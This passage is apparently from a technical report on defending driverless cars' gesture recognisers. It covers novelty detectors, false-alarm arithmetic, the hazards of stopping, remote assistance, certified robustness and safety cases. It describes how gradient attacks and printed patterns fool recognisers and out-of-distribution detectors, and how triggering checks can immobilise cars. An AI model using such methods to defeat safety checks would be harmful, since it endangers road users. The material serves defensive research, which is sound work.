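Even a hardened recogniser will make mistakes, so a car needs checks that run while it drives and a safe response when one of them raises an alarm. One such check, a novelty detector, measures how far an input differs from the training data and rejects anything too unfamiliar. This is too strict for a car with zero-shot recognition, because it would reject the kind of activity that zero-shot recognition is there to handle, such as a flagman's unusual signal at a rural level crossing.

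### Using novelty as a switch

In *Informed Democracy*, Roitberg, Al-Halah and Stiefelhagen (2018) proposed passing unfamiliar activities to a zero-shot model instead of rejecting them, and leaving the rest to an ordinary classifier. To measure novelty, their program runs the last layers of the classifier 100 times, switching off a random part of them each time, and records how much the score for each class varies. It then averages this variation over a selected group of classes whose scores are normally steady when the classifier's answer is right. In one example, the classifier mistook an unseen activity, clapping, for a cartwheel. The scores for "eat" and "laugh" varied more than usual, so the program marked the clip as new.

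On UCF101, a randomly chosen unseen clip had a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen seen one 93% of the time, compared with 75% on HMDB51. Guessing would give 50%. Using the classifier's own confidence instead gave 84% on UCF101 and 68% on HMDB51.

Switching between models helped, but the zero-shot model was weak. When seen classes were also possible answers, a model based on word vectors recognised only 0.1% of unseen UCF101 activities. With the detector choosing which model to use, the figure rose to 13.6%, and a perfect detector would have raised it only to 17.9%. These results may overstate performance on unseen activities, because the network had already trained on Kinetics, which shares many classes with UCF101.

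A switch also gives an attacker a new target. If the attacker makes a seen class, such as an officer's "stop" signal, look unfamiliar, the program sends it to a model that can answer only with unseen classes, so the answer must be wrong. Making an unseen activity look familiar is just as effective. A safer design would run both models on every input and keep the car still if either reported a signal to stop.

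### Why a confident answer can still be an attacked one

The simplest check is to reject answers with low confidence. In the road worker example, "stop" scored 0.89 and "come forward" 0.83 before the attack, and the attack swapped the two scores. The best score and its gap to the second-best are therefore the same for the original and attacked pictures, so a threshold on either would accept both pictures or reject both.

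The percentage that a model attaches to its answer also depends partly on scaling. With only "stop" and "come forward" as possible answers, and for the same scores, a scaling factor τ of 20 gives the winner a probability of 77%, and a τ of 100 gives it more than 99%. In *Uncertainty-aware Models for Deep Learning-based Human Activity Recognition*, Roitberg (2021) found that a popular video network was more than 90% confident about most clips of activities inside a car, although its accuracy was significantly lower. Roitberg trained a second network to choose the scaling for each clip, which made the percentages more realistic. This helps with ordinary errors, but not with an attacker who can raise the wrong class's score as far as necessary.

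### Novelty detectors under attack

Novelty detectors are also neural networks, or calculations on a network's output, and the same gradient methods work against them. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked such detectors by making new pictures look familiar and familiar pictures look new. They treated the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as familiar and pictures from six other datasets as new. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a familiar picture as more familiar than a new one.

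| Detector | New made to look familiar, budget 2 | Budget 8 | Familiar made to look new, budget 2 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 57.8% | 3.8% | 68.4% | 27.9% |
| Distance to the class boundaries | 69.5% | 17.9% | 76.2% | 35.5% |
| The same distance, with ROSS | 81.0% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 59.1% |

A figure of 3.8% is far worse than guessing. The detector almost always rated the attacked new pictures as more familiar than the familiar ones, so it would accept the inputs it was meant to reject.

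ROSS, the defence that Stoica and colleagues propose, adds random noise to 25 copies of each picture and scores them all. Let m be the median score, σ the typical distance of the scores from that median, and t a threshold that 95% of familiar pictures exceed. The final score is

m, if m ≤ t; t + (m − t) · (1 + λ/σ), if m > t

where λ sets the size of the bonus. A picture earns the bonus by scoring well and by scoring steadily, because the scores of new pictures tend to jump about when noise is added.

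At a budget of 8, ROSS raised detection only slightly above chance. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, its best results were below 45%. Even these figures may be too high, because the attack followed the gradient of the original score and did not account for the noisy copies. Without any attack, one version of ROSS averaged 84.7%, but at a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 46% of the other.

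Steadiness under noise can also be a sign that a picture has been attacked. *Beyond False Stability* reports that, on eight datasets with closely similar classes, weak noise shifted CLIP's features slightly less for attacked pictures than for unaltered ones. A check that treated steadiness as a sign of safety would have slightly favoured the attacked pictures. The paper's own defence uses stronger noise for this reason.

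Hardening the recogniser does not automatically harden the detector. *HALO* (2025) shows this with a two-dimensional example in which perfect resistance was possible, and concludes that a model also has to train on attacked examples of things outside its classes. If those examples include people making unusual signals, the training will teach a gesture recogniser to reject the activities that zero-shot recognition is supposed to handle. A developer who retrains the recogniser should also test the detector again. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training, and many of the detectors did worse when the training method changed. The network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked.

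### Checking against other evidence

Two sensors can check each other only on what both measure. Lidar cannot confirm what a hand signal means, but it can check whether the scene fits the signal. For example, an officer who waves a car into a junction has normally stopped the cross traffic first, and lidar and radar can measure whether that traffic is standing still.

Published data are another source the vehicle can check, and no printed pattern can alter them. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange provides live information on lane closures and detours, though Tandon and colleagues point out that its coverage is limited. The exchange would not list an officer who has just stepped into a junction after a crash.

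Checks over time compare the current reading with earlier ones. If the reading changes from "stop" to "come forward" while the person's arm has barely moved, something is probably wrong. The program also needs a rule for when the person disappears from view, as an officer did before the Waymo collision that Claims Journal reported. A cautious rule would keep "stop" in force until the car detects a clear signal to go or establishes that the officer has left, though the car would sometimes keep waiting after the officer had gone. This rule doesn't help if a pattern misleads the recogniser from the first frame, because the readings are then consistently wrong.

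A second model can check for signs of an attack on the first. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP to compare each picture with a set of text prompts. For most attacks, the method clearly separated attacked pictures from unaltered ones. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both search for the smallest change that will fool a model, were the hardest to detect. But CLIP is public and easy to attack, so an attacker who knows about the second model can try to fool both at once. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), like *Beyond False Stability*, assumes an attacker who has CLIP but does not know the defence.

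Fixed rules on the planned path, like those in Waymo's checking layer, can work without the recogniser's label. But they can conflict, as they did in the school-bus recall. According to NHTSA, Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from putting keeping out of other vehicles' way ahead of the duty to wait for the bus. Someone has to set each such priority in advance, including that of an officer's directions over a red light.

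### Ten thousand false alarms for each attack

How useful an alarm is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one scene in a million is under attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary scenes. Then

false alarms per attack caught = (999,999 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.95) ≈ 10,500

Both rates are much better than any in the tests by Stoica and colleagues. For a fleet that drives two million miles a week and meets one relevant scene per mile, this detector would raise about 20,000 false alarms and catch about two attacks a week.

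An alarm of this kind must not stop the car in traffic. If one sudden stop in 10,000 led to a collision, the detector would cause about one collision for every attack it caught, even though some of those attacks would not have caused a crash. The other 10,000 or so stops for each attack caught would still delay people and block roads.

Requiring two detectors to agree would help a lot if their errors were independent. The false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01% and the detection rate to 90%, leaving about 110 false alarms for each attack caught. But the same rain, glare or odd clothing can trigger false alarms in both. If the second detector also fires on 30% of the first one's false alarms, there are about 3,300 false alarms for each attack caught.

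The alarm is more useful where a false one does little harm. A car waiting at a junction could run the check only when the recogniser reports a signal to go, and respond to an alarm by waiting a few seconds longer. Attackers who want the car to move would concentrate on these signals. If one in 10,000 of them were under attack, the same detector would raise about 105 false alarms per attack caught, each of which would briefly delay a car that was already stopped.

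### When stopping does harm

A car that cannot continue safely should reach a minimal risk condition, which means stopping or entering whatever other state is safest. The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. It applies, for example, when a car leaves its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions it is designed for). In practice the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Tandon and colleagues argue that this approach assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary car.

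A robotaxi that stops can block other traffic, including emergency vehicles. In 2026 one stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it out of the way by hand. In 2023 around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach district, and other traffic could not get round them. Several other robotaxis in Austin pulled over in severe weather, as their makers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. During a power cut, stationary robotaxis forced human drivers to swerve around them.

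Stopping can also injure someone directly. Tandon and colleagues cite testimony about a pedestrian who was hit by a human driver and then dragged by a driverless car. Elsewhere they describe a car, apparently the same one, that stopped suddenly with a pedestrian pinned under a tyre. The right response depends on knowing where the person is, because a rule that always moves the car to the kerb would endanger anyone underneath it.

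These cases show that stopping has to count as an action with its own risks, including in the false-alarm calculation. They can't show what share of stops do harm, because they come from news reports, hearings and city records, which rarely mention a stop that went well.

### Attacking the fallback itself

It is easier for an attacker to immobilise a car than to make it drive into a junction. Triggering one check is enough to stop the car, while a dangerous movement requires a particular wrong reading that gets past every check. If a car has five independent checks and an attacker has a 20% chance of triggering each, the chance of stopping the car is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Adding a sixth such check raises it to 74%.

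Stoica and colleagues carried out the digital version of this attack by making familiar pictures look new. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for treating every attacked picture of a familiar thing as novel, which produces many needless alarms. At the roadside, an attacker could use a printed pattern that sets off the detector, or a striped one that creates a false obstacle, as in the stereo-camera tests. Neither pattern would have to imitate anything in particular.

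Because all the cars in a fleet run similar software, one poster at a busy corner could stop every car that reaches it. Nobhas reported such an attack, but the ten cars in North Beach give an idea of the result. A fleet operator could reduce the disruption by rerouting later cars after the first one or two stop, and by having each stopped car move slowly to the kerb, guided by its obstacle sensors.

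### Slowing, rerouting and asking for help

The alternatives to stopping also have weaknesses. The delays in the table are rough estimates for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour.

| Response | Delay | Main weakness | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | About 2 seconds | Blocks traffic and ambulances | North Beach, 2023 |
| Slow down | About 1 second to halve the speed | The car still reaches the hazard | Flooded lanes, 2026 |
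| Take another route | Until the next turning | The new route may be closed or forbidden | Freeway construction zones, 2026 |
| Ask a remote worker | Seconds to minutes | Queues, wrong answers, and the car has to know that it needs help | School bus in Austin, 2026 |

Slowing is the least disruptive response if an alarm turns out to be false. At 30 miles per hour a car covers 40 metres in 3 seconds, and at 15 it takes 6, which gives the recogniser twice as many frames to correct an error. But the car has to stop if the doubt remains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop for a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross.

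Rerouting keeps the road clear if there is a turn before the hazard. But a detour around one danger can lead into another, as may have happened in the construction-zone incidents that NHTSA recorded. Hogan raises the related problem that police might direct a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

#### What a remote worker can and cannot fix

In remote assistance, a remote worker advises the car, which still drives itself. Tandon and colleagues report that one robotaxi company told US lawmakers its remote workers do not "control, steer, or drive" the vehicles. In teleoperation, the remote person does drive, using cameras, a wheel and pedals, and in some systems a headset to hear sounds around the car. Connection delay matters much more in teleoperation, because even at 15 miles per hour a car travels more than 3 metres in half a second.

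A remote worker is a good check on faint perturbations, because a person can still read the gesture when the change is too small to notice. But after a successful attack the recogniser may give its wrong answer a high confidence score, so a car that requests help only at low confidence would not request it. It would be safer to base requests on what the car is about to do, for example by requesting help whenever a recognised gesture would send it into a junction against a red light. The remote worker can still give a wrong answer, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

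The number of remote workers is a problem mainly when many cars ask for help at once. Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 on duty at any time. If each false alarm took two minutes to resolve, 20,000 a week would keep only about four people busy around the clock. But if a power cut or an attack made 1,000 cars ask for help at the same time, the last would wait about 28 minutes. The Washington Times reported that one passenger in a Waymo car that drove into a construction zone said "no one was picking up".

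Senator Markey's office (2026) told NHTSA that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote workers differ widely, and urged it to investigate. A safety estimate that relies on remote help would need the specific company's error rate and waiting times.

### How robotaxis respond to police and firefighters

The published evidence on how deployed robotaxis handle gestures is limited and mixed. Tandon and colleagues cite an independent review of first-responder protocols by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, which found that certain commercial robotaxis can respond to traffic police gestures. The review is evidence that the cars have this ability, but it does not give an error rate. A few months after Tandon and colleagues' paper, Waymo recalled cars that, in Rivers's words, "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals".

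Accuracy figures from laboratory tests are higher than road experience would suggest. Tandon and colleagues also cite a network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.625 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 8 metres in that time. The tests used a standard set of gestures in controlled conditions, so it is unclear how well the network would work in smoke or bad weather, or with a partly hidden officer, all of which are common at emergencies.

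Regulators have concentrated on emergency scenes as a whole. In July 2026 NHTSA announced that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and it sent a letter to all developers of such cars. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In the letter, NHTSA calls this a "functional insufficiency", which treats it as a fault in the product.

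California has gone further. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the penalty applies when a car is in the way for more than 30 minutes. This gives companies a reason to staff their remote teams for a surge, but half an hour is a very long time for an ambulance to wait. First responders need preparation too. A project led by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute found gaps in knowledge and policy and produced a guide to help them deal with automated vehicles.

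Tandon and colleagues propose that the recogniser give the planner two estimates, one of what the gesture means and one of whether the person has the authority to give it. A car that is sure someone is signalling "come forward" but unsure that the person is an officer could then stay where it is and ask a remote worker. If it is sure of the officer but not the gesture, it could wait for the officer to repeat it, which people directing traffic do anyway when a driver hesitates.

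## How much test evidence is enough

A recogniser that reads 300 "stop" signals correctly in a row may still misread one in a hundred. If the true failure rate is F and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of F at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

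Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, used this formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the answer is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

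Fleets have grown since then. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars would cover 275 million miles in under three years. But evidence for a gesture recogniser should be counted in signals rather than miles. If a fleet meets 1,000 officers' stop signals a week, and its operator wants to show that the cars dangerously misread fewer than one in 100,000, it needs 300,000 signals without a dangerous misreading, which would take almost six years. One such misreading in n signals raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A software update can also introduce a fault that the old version didn't have, as Waymo's release of August 2025 did for school buses, so strictly the count starts again with each update.

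The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 clips show only ten officers, and the recogniser's errors depend on how each officer moves, the test amounts to ten trials and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%.

### Counting activities as well as clips

A developer who relies on zero-shot recognition wants to make a claim about untested activities. For that claim, each activity counts as one trial, however many clips of it there are. Suppose the developer holds out 50 activities and the recogniser handles all of them safely. By the formula with n = 50, the recogniser could still fail on up to 5.8% of similar activities.

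Filming each of the 50 activities a thousand times would make the results for those activities more certain but would leave the 5.8% limit unchanged. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 activities, and lowering it to 0.1% takes almost 3,000, over four times as many as there are classes in the largest version of Kinetics. A perfect score on all 4,800 items of the *SafeGesture* benchmark would still leave a limit of about 6%, because the items cover only 48 combinations of gesture and setting.

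Even the 5.8% holds only if the developer drew the 50 activities at random from those the car will encounter. Real lists contain activities that somebody could name, find on YouTube or ask an actor to perform. A developer who had never seen a rolling roadblock would not think to include one.

Labelling every activity in randomly chosen stretches of a fleet's recordings would come closer to a random draw, but most of the sample would be common activities. An activity that makes up one in 10,000 encounters has a 0.5% chance of appearing in 50 draws. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, at least indicates how often unlisted kinds of activity will turn up. It divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 10,000 labelled encounters include 200 such kinds, about one future encounter in 50 will be of a kind not yet on the list.

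### Why these limits do not apply to an attacker

An attacker searches for inputs that cause errors instead of choosing them at random. Suppose a tester adds random noise of up to four brightness levels to a picture of a road worker a million times, and the recogniser outputs "stop" every time. Such noise then causes an error at most about three times in a million. A gradient attack limited to the same four levels could still succeed at the first attempt. An attacker can also reuse a pattern that works, so a failure that is extremely rare among random inputs may happen every time the attacker wants it to.

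### Randomised smoothing

Some methods provide a mathematical guarantee against every change up to a stated size, including changes that no tester has thought of. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that applies to any classifier f. Their method makes many copies of a picture x, adds different random noise to each, and runs f on all of them. The smoothed classifier g gives the most common answer:

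g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

The noise follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change smaller than R can alter the answer of g:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

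The guarantee works because changing the picture only moves the centre of a wide cloud of noisy copies. After a small move, the new cloud still overlaps most of the old one, so the share of copies classified as "stop" cannot drop suddenly. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose that share fastest and proved that even for this one, "stop" remains the most common classification up to the distance R.

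Suppose σ is 0.25 and f answers "stop" for 90% of the copies and "come forward" for 10%. Then R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. This is a straight-line distance, found by squaring the change to each value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by one level of 255 gives a distance of

√150,528 / 255 = 1.52

The guarantee would cover a change of 81 levels to a single value, but not a change of one level to every value in the picture, which is almost five times the guaranteed distance. Attack tests commonly allow each value to change by up to 4 levels, which corresponds to a distance of up to 6.09.

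Running more copies increases R only slowly. The program can only estimate p_A, and the zero-failure formula limits how high the estimate can go for a given number of copies. If all of 100 copies are classified as "stop", p_A is at least 97% with 95% confidence, and R is 0.47. With 10,000 unanimous copies, R is 0.86, and reaching 1.52 would take about five billion.

Stronger noise gives a larger R but hides more of the picture. With σ at 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures, and on 49% with a guarantee out to distance 0.5. With σ at 1.0, it was right on 44%, and on 12% with a guarantee out to distance 3.

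The guarantee covers only g, so the car would have to run the model on many noisy copies of every frame. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes averaging over thousands or even hundreds of thousands of samples, and notes that changing the prompts creates a new classifier to certify. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that answer in sentences and reports little loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples. But even with 100 copies per frame, a camera that takes 30 frames a second would require 3,000 runs a second.

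Another approach needs no sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a network whose output can never change by more than its input does, so the top class's lead in a single run gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the top class. The network scales to between one and two billion parameters and improves guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet at distance 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this type. A developer could not simply convert CLIP to this design, because many vision-language models use attention, an operation with no straightforward limit on how much its output can change relative to its input.

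### Guarantees for zero-shot models

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, applied the noise method to a vision-language model's features instead of its final answer. This gives a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the features of an attacked picture and those of the original. They left the image network unchanged but added small trained modules before and after it to reduce the effect of the noise. The table shows their results for SigLIP 2, the best of the models they tested on both tasks.

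| Task | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Right with a guarantee at 0.25 | Right with a guarantee at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a photograph's caption, zero-shot | 0.125 | 67.7% | 29.2% | 0.0% |
| The same task | 0.25 | 67.7% | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| 50 ImageNet classes, with a classifier trained on them | 0.5 | 97.7% | 85.6% | 81.3% |

The zero-shot guarantees are much weaker because many captions are close in meaning, so a small shift in the features can put a wrong one first. The researchers' formula for the lowest cosine that keeps the answer safe shows how much this matters for gestures:

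γ = √(1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ)))

Here a and b are the scores of the winning class and its rival, and ρ is the cosine between the two class descriptions. In the road worker example, "stop" scores 0.89, "come forward" scores 0.83 and ρ is 0.5, which makes γ 0.998. The guarantee covers no change unless the features of the noisy copies have an average cosine above 0.998 with the original features. The results for SigLIP 2 at noise 0.25 imply an average of roughly 0.94, so a pair of gestures this similar would get no guarantee.

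Video adds a further difficulty because the distance grows with the number of frames. Changing every value by one level gives a distance of 1.52 for one frame and 8.6 for 32 frames. Longer clips may tolerate stronger noise, as larger images do, which would partly offset this increase. Nobody appears to have published a guarantee for zero-shot activity recognition in video.

### Guarantees against patches

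Smoothing does not help against printed patterns because they change the picture too much. A patch 32 pixels wide that changes each value by 100 levels moves the picture a distance of 22 from the original. Patch defences instead cover parts of the picture with blank masks, placed so that every possible patch lies completely inside at least one mask.

The usual method compares the model's answers under one mask and under two. If the first mask hides the patch, the model gives the right answer, and in a picture with a guarantee, adding a second mask never changes it. If the first mask leaves the patch visible, the model may give a wrong answer, but some second mask will hide the patch and restore the right answer. The program can therefore accept an answer that stays the same under every second mask.

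*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks and raises guaranteed accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over PatchCleanser, an established two-mask method. It assumes one patch of known size, covering up to 3% of the picture, and leaves video models to future work. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch guarantees to pictures with several correct labels, such as most street scenes.

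These methods normally certify unattacked pictures in advance, but a car may receive a picture that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can certify such pictures too, by using up to four masks at once. The table compares the method with PatchCURE, a leading earlier defence, on ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide. Each figure is the share of pictures that the defence both classified correctly and certified. The attacked pictures include only those whose patch fooled the undefended model.

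| Patch width | PatchCURE, unattacked | MRCert, unattacked | PatchCURE, attacked | MRCert, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 63.5% | 57.8% | 0.0% | 35.1% |
| 32 pixels | 53.4% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 24.8% |

These patches are small. If the software crops the picture to a road worker 1.8 metres tall, 32 pixels correspond to about 26 centimetres, less than the width of a jacket. Defending against two patches is harder. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor another leading defence could certify any picture against two patches 48 pixels wide. In the *Dynamic Deception* tests, the misleading picture was split between two pedestrians' shirts. MRCert's checks took about 2.4 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

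Guaranteeing an alarm is easier than guaranteeing the right answer, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do it. An alarm would be enough for a signal such as "come forward", because a stationary car can respond by waiting.

#### A guarantee for a whole run

In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) extended masking to models that turn camera images and instructions directly into a robot's movements. Their program accepts a movement only if it stays close to the movements the model outputs under every choice of second mask, and a run has a guarantee only if this holds at every step. In simulated patch attacks, 62% to 94% of runs, depending on the model, succeeded with a guarantee.

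On a real robot arm, a patch cut the success rate from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, but only three of the ten runs succeeded with a guarantee. That result is consistent with a true rate of guaranteed success anywhere from 7% to 65%.

The guarantee is that the robot acts much as it would have with the patch hidden. It covers success at the task only if those actions would have worked. The researchers also set the threshold so that up to half of unattacked runs could fail the check, and that limit assumes that future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A car that fails the check on many ordinary approaches would need another way to decide whether to move.

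### A stable answer can still be wrong

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of such guarantees, stresses that a certificate means only that the answer will not change within the stated distance. A program that always answers "come forward" would earn an unlimited certificate for every picture. An attacked picture can also earn a certificate if the attacker has pushed it far enough into the wrong class. Researchers avoid this problem by counting only correct answers on labelled test pictures, but a car on the road has no labels. MRCert addresses the problem for patches, provided that the picture contains at most one patch and that the model would have been right without it.

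Distance-based guarantees usually don't cover rotations or shifts of the image, a sign with the word "GO", or an impostor in a uniform. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker work out where to search, so developers should restrict access to them.

A guarantee for every clip of 50 activities rules out certain attacks on those clips, but it has the same sampling problem. It does not cover a new clip or a 51st activity, for which the 5.8% limit still applies.

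### What a failed attack campaign shows

Expert attackers can try things that no guarantee covers, such as large patches, written signs and changes in lighting. But *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) warns that if they fail, a stronger attack may still succeed. For example, Xia and colleagues attacked CLIP, protected by their defence, at a distance of 8. They counted a picture as protected if its features had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original features. An ordinary gradient attack left 79.8% of pictures protected, but a version that adjusts its own step size left only 5.4%. Testing with only the ordinary attack would have overstated the protection almost fifteenfold.

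Repeated campaigns are better evidence, and the zero-failure formula can show how much better if each team counts as one trial. The count is by team because a team may make a million attempts that all depend on the same few ideas. If three independent teams fail, the upper limit on the chance that another team like them would succeed is 63%. With ten teams the limit is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 teams. Real teams read the same papers and use the same software, so they are less independent than this assumes. The limit also doesn't cover attackers with more time, or with methods invented later.

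A developer can check how good a test team is by planting weaknesses in a copy of the recogniser. If the team finds only two of ten, its failure to break the real recogniser is weak evidence that the recogniser is safe. When two teams find weaknesses in the real one, the developer can use the overlap between their lists to estimate roughly how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12 gestures that it can make the recogniser misread as "come forward", the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20, of which the teams have found 16. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

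#### Effort and stopping rules

A clean result can be very weak evidence if the developer keeps retesting until one appears. Suppose the developer requires 60 clean trials, enough for an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate. A recogniser that fails 5% of the time passes this test only 4.6% of the time. But if the developer makes a trivial change after each failed test and tries again, the chance of passing within 20 attempts is 61%. The developer should therefore fix the number of trials in advance, report every failed test, and check each repair on new clips.

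An attack campaign also needs a stopping rule set in advance, such as 40 working days per team or a fixed number of queries to the model. Stopping because a week has passed without a successful attack tends to make the recogniser look more robust than it is. Teams should continue after their first success, because the developer needs to know how many gestures are vulnerable and how small a change is enough to fool the recogniser.

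The report should give each team's working days, computing time, number of queries and access to the model, and the effort the first success took. It should list failed attacks as well as successful ones. Without these details, "no successful attacks" could mean only that someone spent an afternoon with a public toolkit. It would be more useful to report, for example, that three teams with full access each spent 40 days trying to make the model classify the officer's "stop" as "come forward", that none succeeded with a patch under 30 centimetres wide, and that one succeeded with a 50-centimetre patch on day 12.

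## The safety case and the rules it has to satisfy

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects test results, such as a failed attack campaign, to the decision to put a car on the road. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the United Nations' draft rules on automated driving. The draft sets no numerical performance limits, so the manufacturer has to choose the limits and show that the car meets them.

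### A worked case for an officer's gesture

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to show that its cars respond safely to police officers directing traffic by hand. Its top claim might be that the car's response to an officer's hand signals creates no unreasonable risk in one named city, on lit streets with speed limits up to 30 miles per hour. The claim would have to hold even if someone at the roadside has a copy of the recogniser and displays a printed pattern up to 50 centimetres wide.

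Each condition limits what the company has to prove. Police in other cities may signal differently, and a large enough pattern could hide the officer. The company also needs to put a number on "unreasonable". Suppose it accepts one accidental entry into a closed junction every ten years. If its fleet meets 1,000 stop signals a week, that is one entry per 520,000 signals.

Five claims support the top one.

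| Claim | Main evidence | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows which errors are dangerous | A table of activities, errors and consequences; incident records | Some, to check the table against real scenes |
| The recogniser reads ordinary signals well enough | Recordings of officers it has not trained on, scored separately for each signal | Yes, for every signal |
| The stated attacker cannot turn "stop" into a signal to go | White-box attacks; printed patterns on a test track | Partly |
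| The rest of the car contains most misreadings | Deliberately inserted misreadings, in a simulator and on a track | None for the inserted gesture |
| The company will notice when any of this stops being true | Regular review of recordings; incident reports | Yes, after the event |

The claim about hazards is the hardest to finish, because the table can't include errors nobody has thought of. A reviewer can at least check that it includes errors that have already happened, such as an officer disappearing behind a van or a remote worker giving the wrong answer.

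Combining the claims about ordinary performance and containment reduces the amount of driving needed as evidence. Showing from driving alone that the car wrongly enters fewer than one closed junction in 520,000 would take about 1.6 million signals without a failure, or 30 years of the fleet's driving. If the company instead inserts 300 misreadings into its driving software and the car stays out of the junction every time, containment fails at most about once in 100 misreadings. The recogniser then only has to misread fewer than one signal in 5,200, which about 15,600 signals without an error would show. The fleet meets that many in 16 weeks, and a person who spends 30 seconds on each could label them in 130 hours.

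This saving holds only if the 300 insertions resemble the scenes in which the recogniser makes errors. If it errs mostly in heavy rain, when the lidar also works less well, insertions on dry days will overstate how well its errors are contained. The calculation also covers only accidental errors, so the claim about attacks needs separate evidence.

#### Where the missing labels leave a gap

The tester can check part of the attack claim without labels, by attacking recordings and counting how often the answer changes from "stop" to a signal to go. The performance claim covers whether the original answer was right.

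The company can collect labelled recordings of the standard signals, but it may have none of a gesture that the recogniser handles only through a description, such as an officer's improvised warning with a torch. The performance claim then has no evidence for that gesture. Results for other gestures give some reason for hope, but the company cannot assume how far they carry over, because the claim is supposed to establish that.

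The company could exclude such gestures from the top claim, but the car would still meet them. A better remedy is to change the design so that the safety case no longer depends on reading them. The planner could allow only labelled signals to release a waiting car. That removes one danger, but the recogniser might still mistake an improvised gesture for the labelled "come forward". The company would therefore have to test the recogniser on gestures held out from training.

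The rule does not help when the car misses an officer's "stop" signal at a green light. To handle that, the company could train a detector on labelled pictures of officers standing in the road and make the car wait whenever it detects one, until the officer leaves or gives a labelled signal to go. The safety case would then depend on recognising officers, for which labels exist. However, the car would also wait for officers who are only talking to a colleague.

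### What the standards cover

Several engineering standards apply to this car, each covering errors with different causes. Suppose a pedestrian in a patterned shirt appears beside an officer just as the recogniser wrongly reports "come forward", and the car enters the junction. If a fault in the car's computer caused the wrong output, ISO 26262 applies. If the pattern caused it and the pedestrian didn't intend to deceive the car, ISO 21448 applies. If the pedestrian wore the shirt to deceive the car, ISO/SAE 21434 applies.

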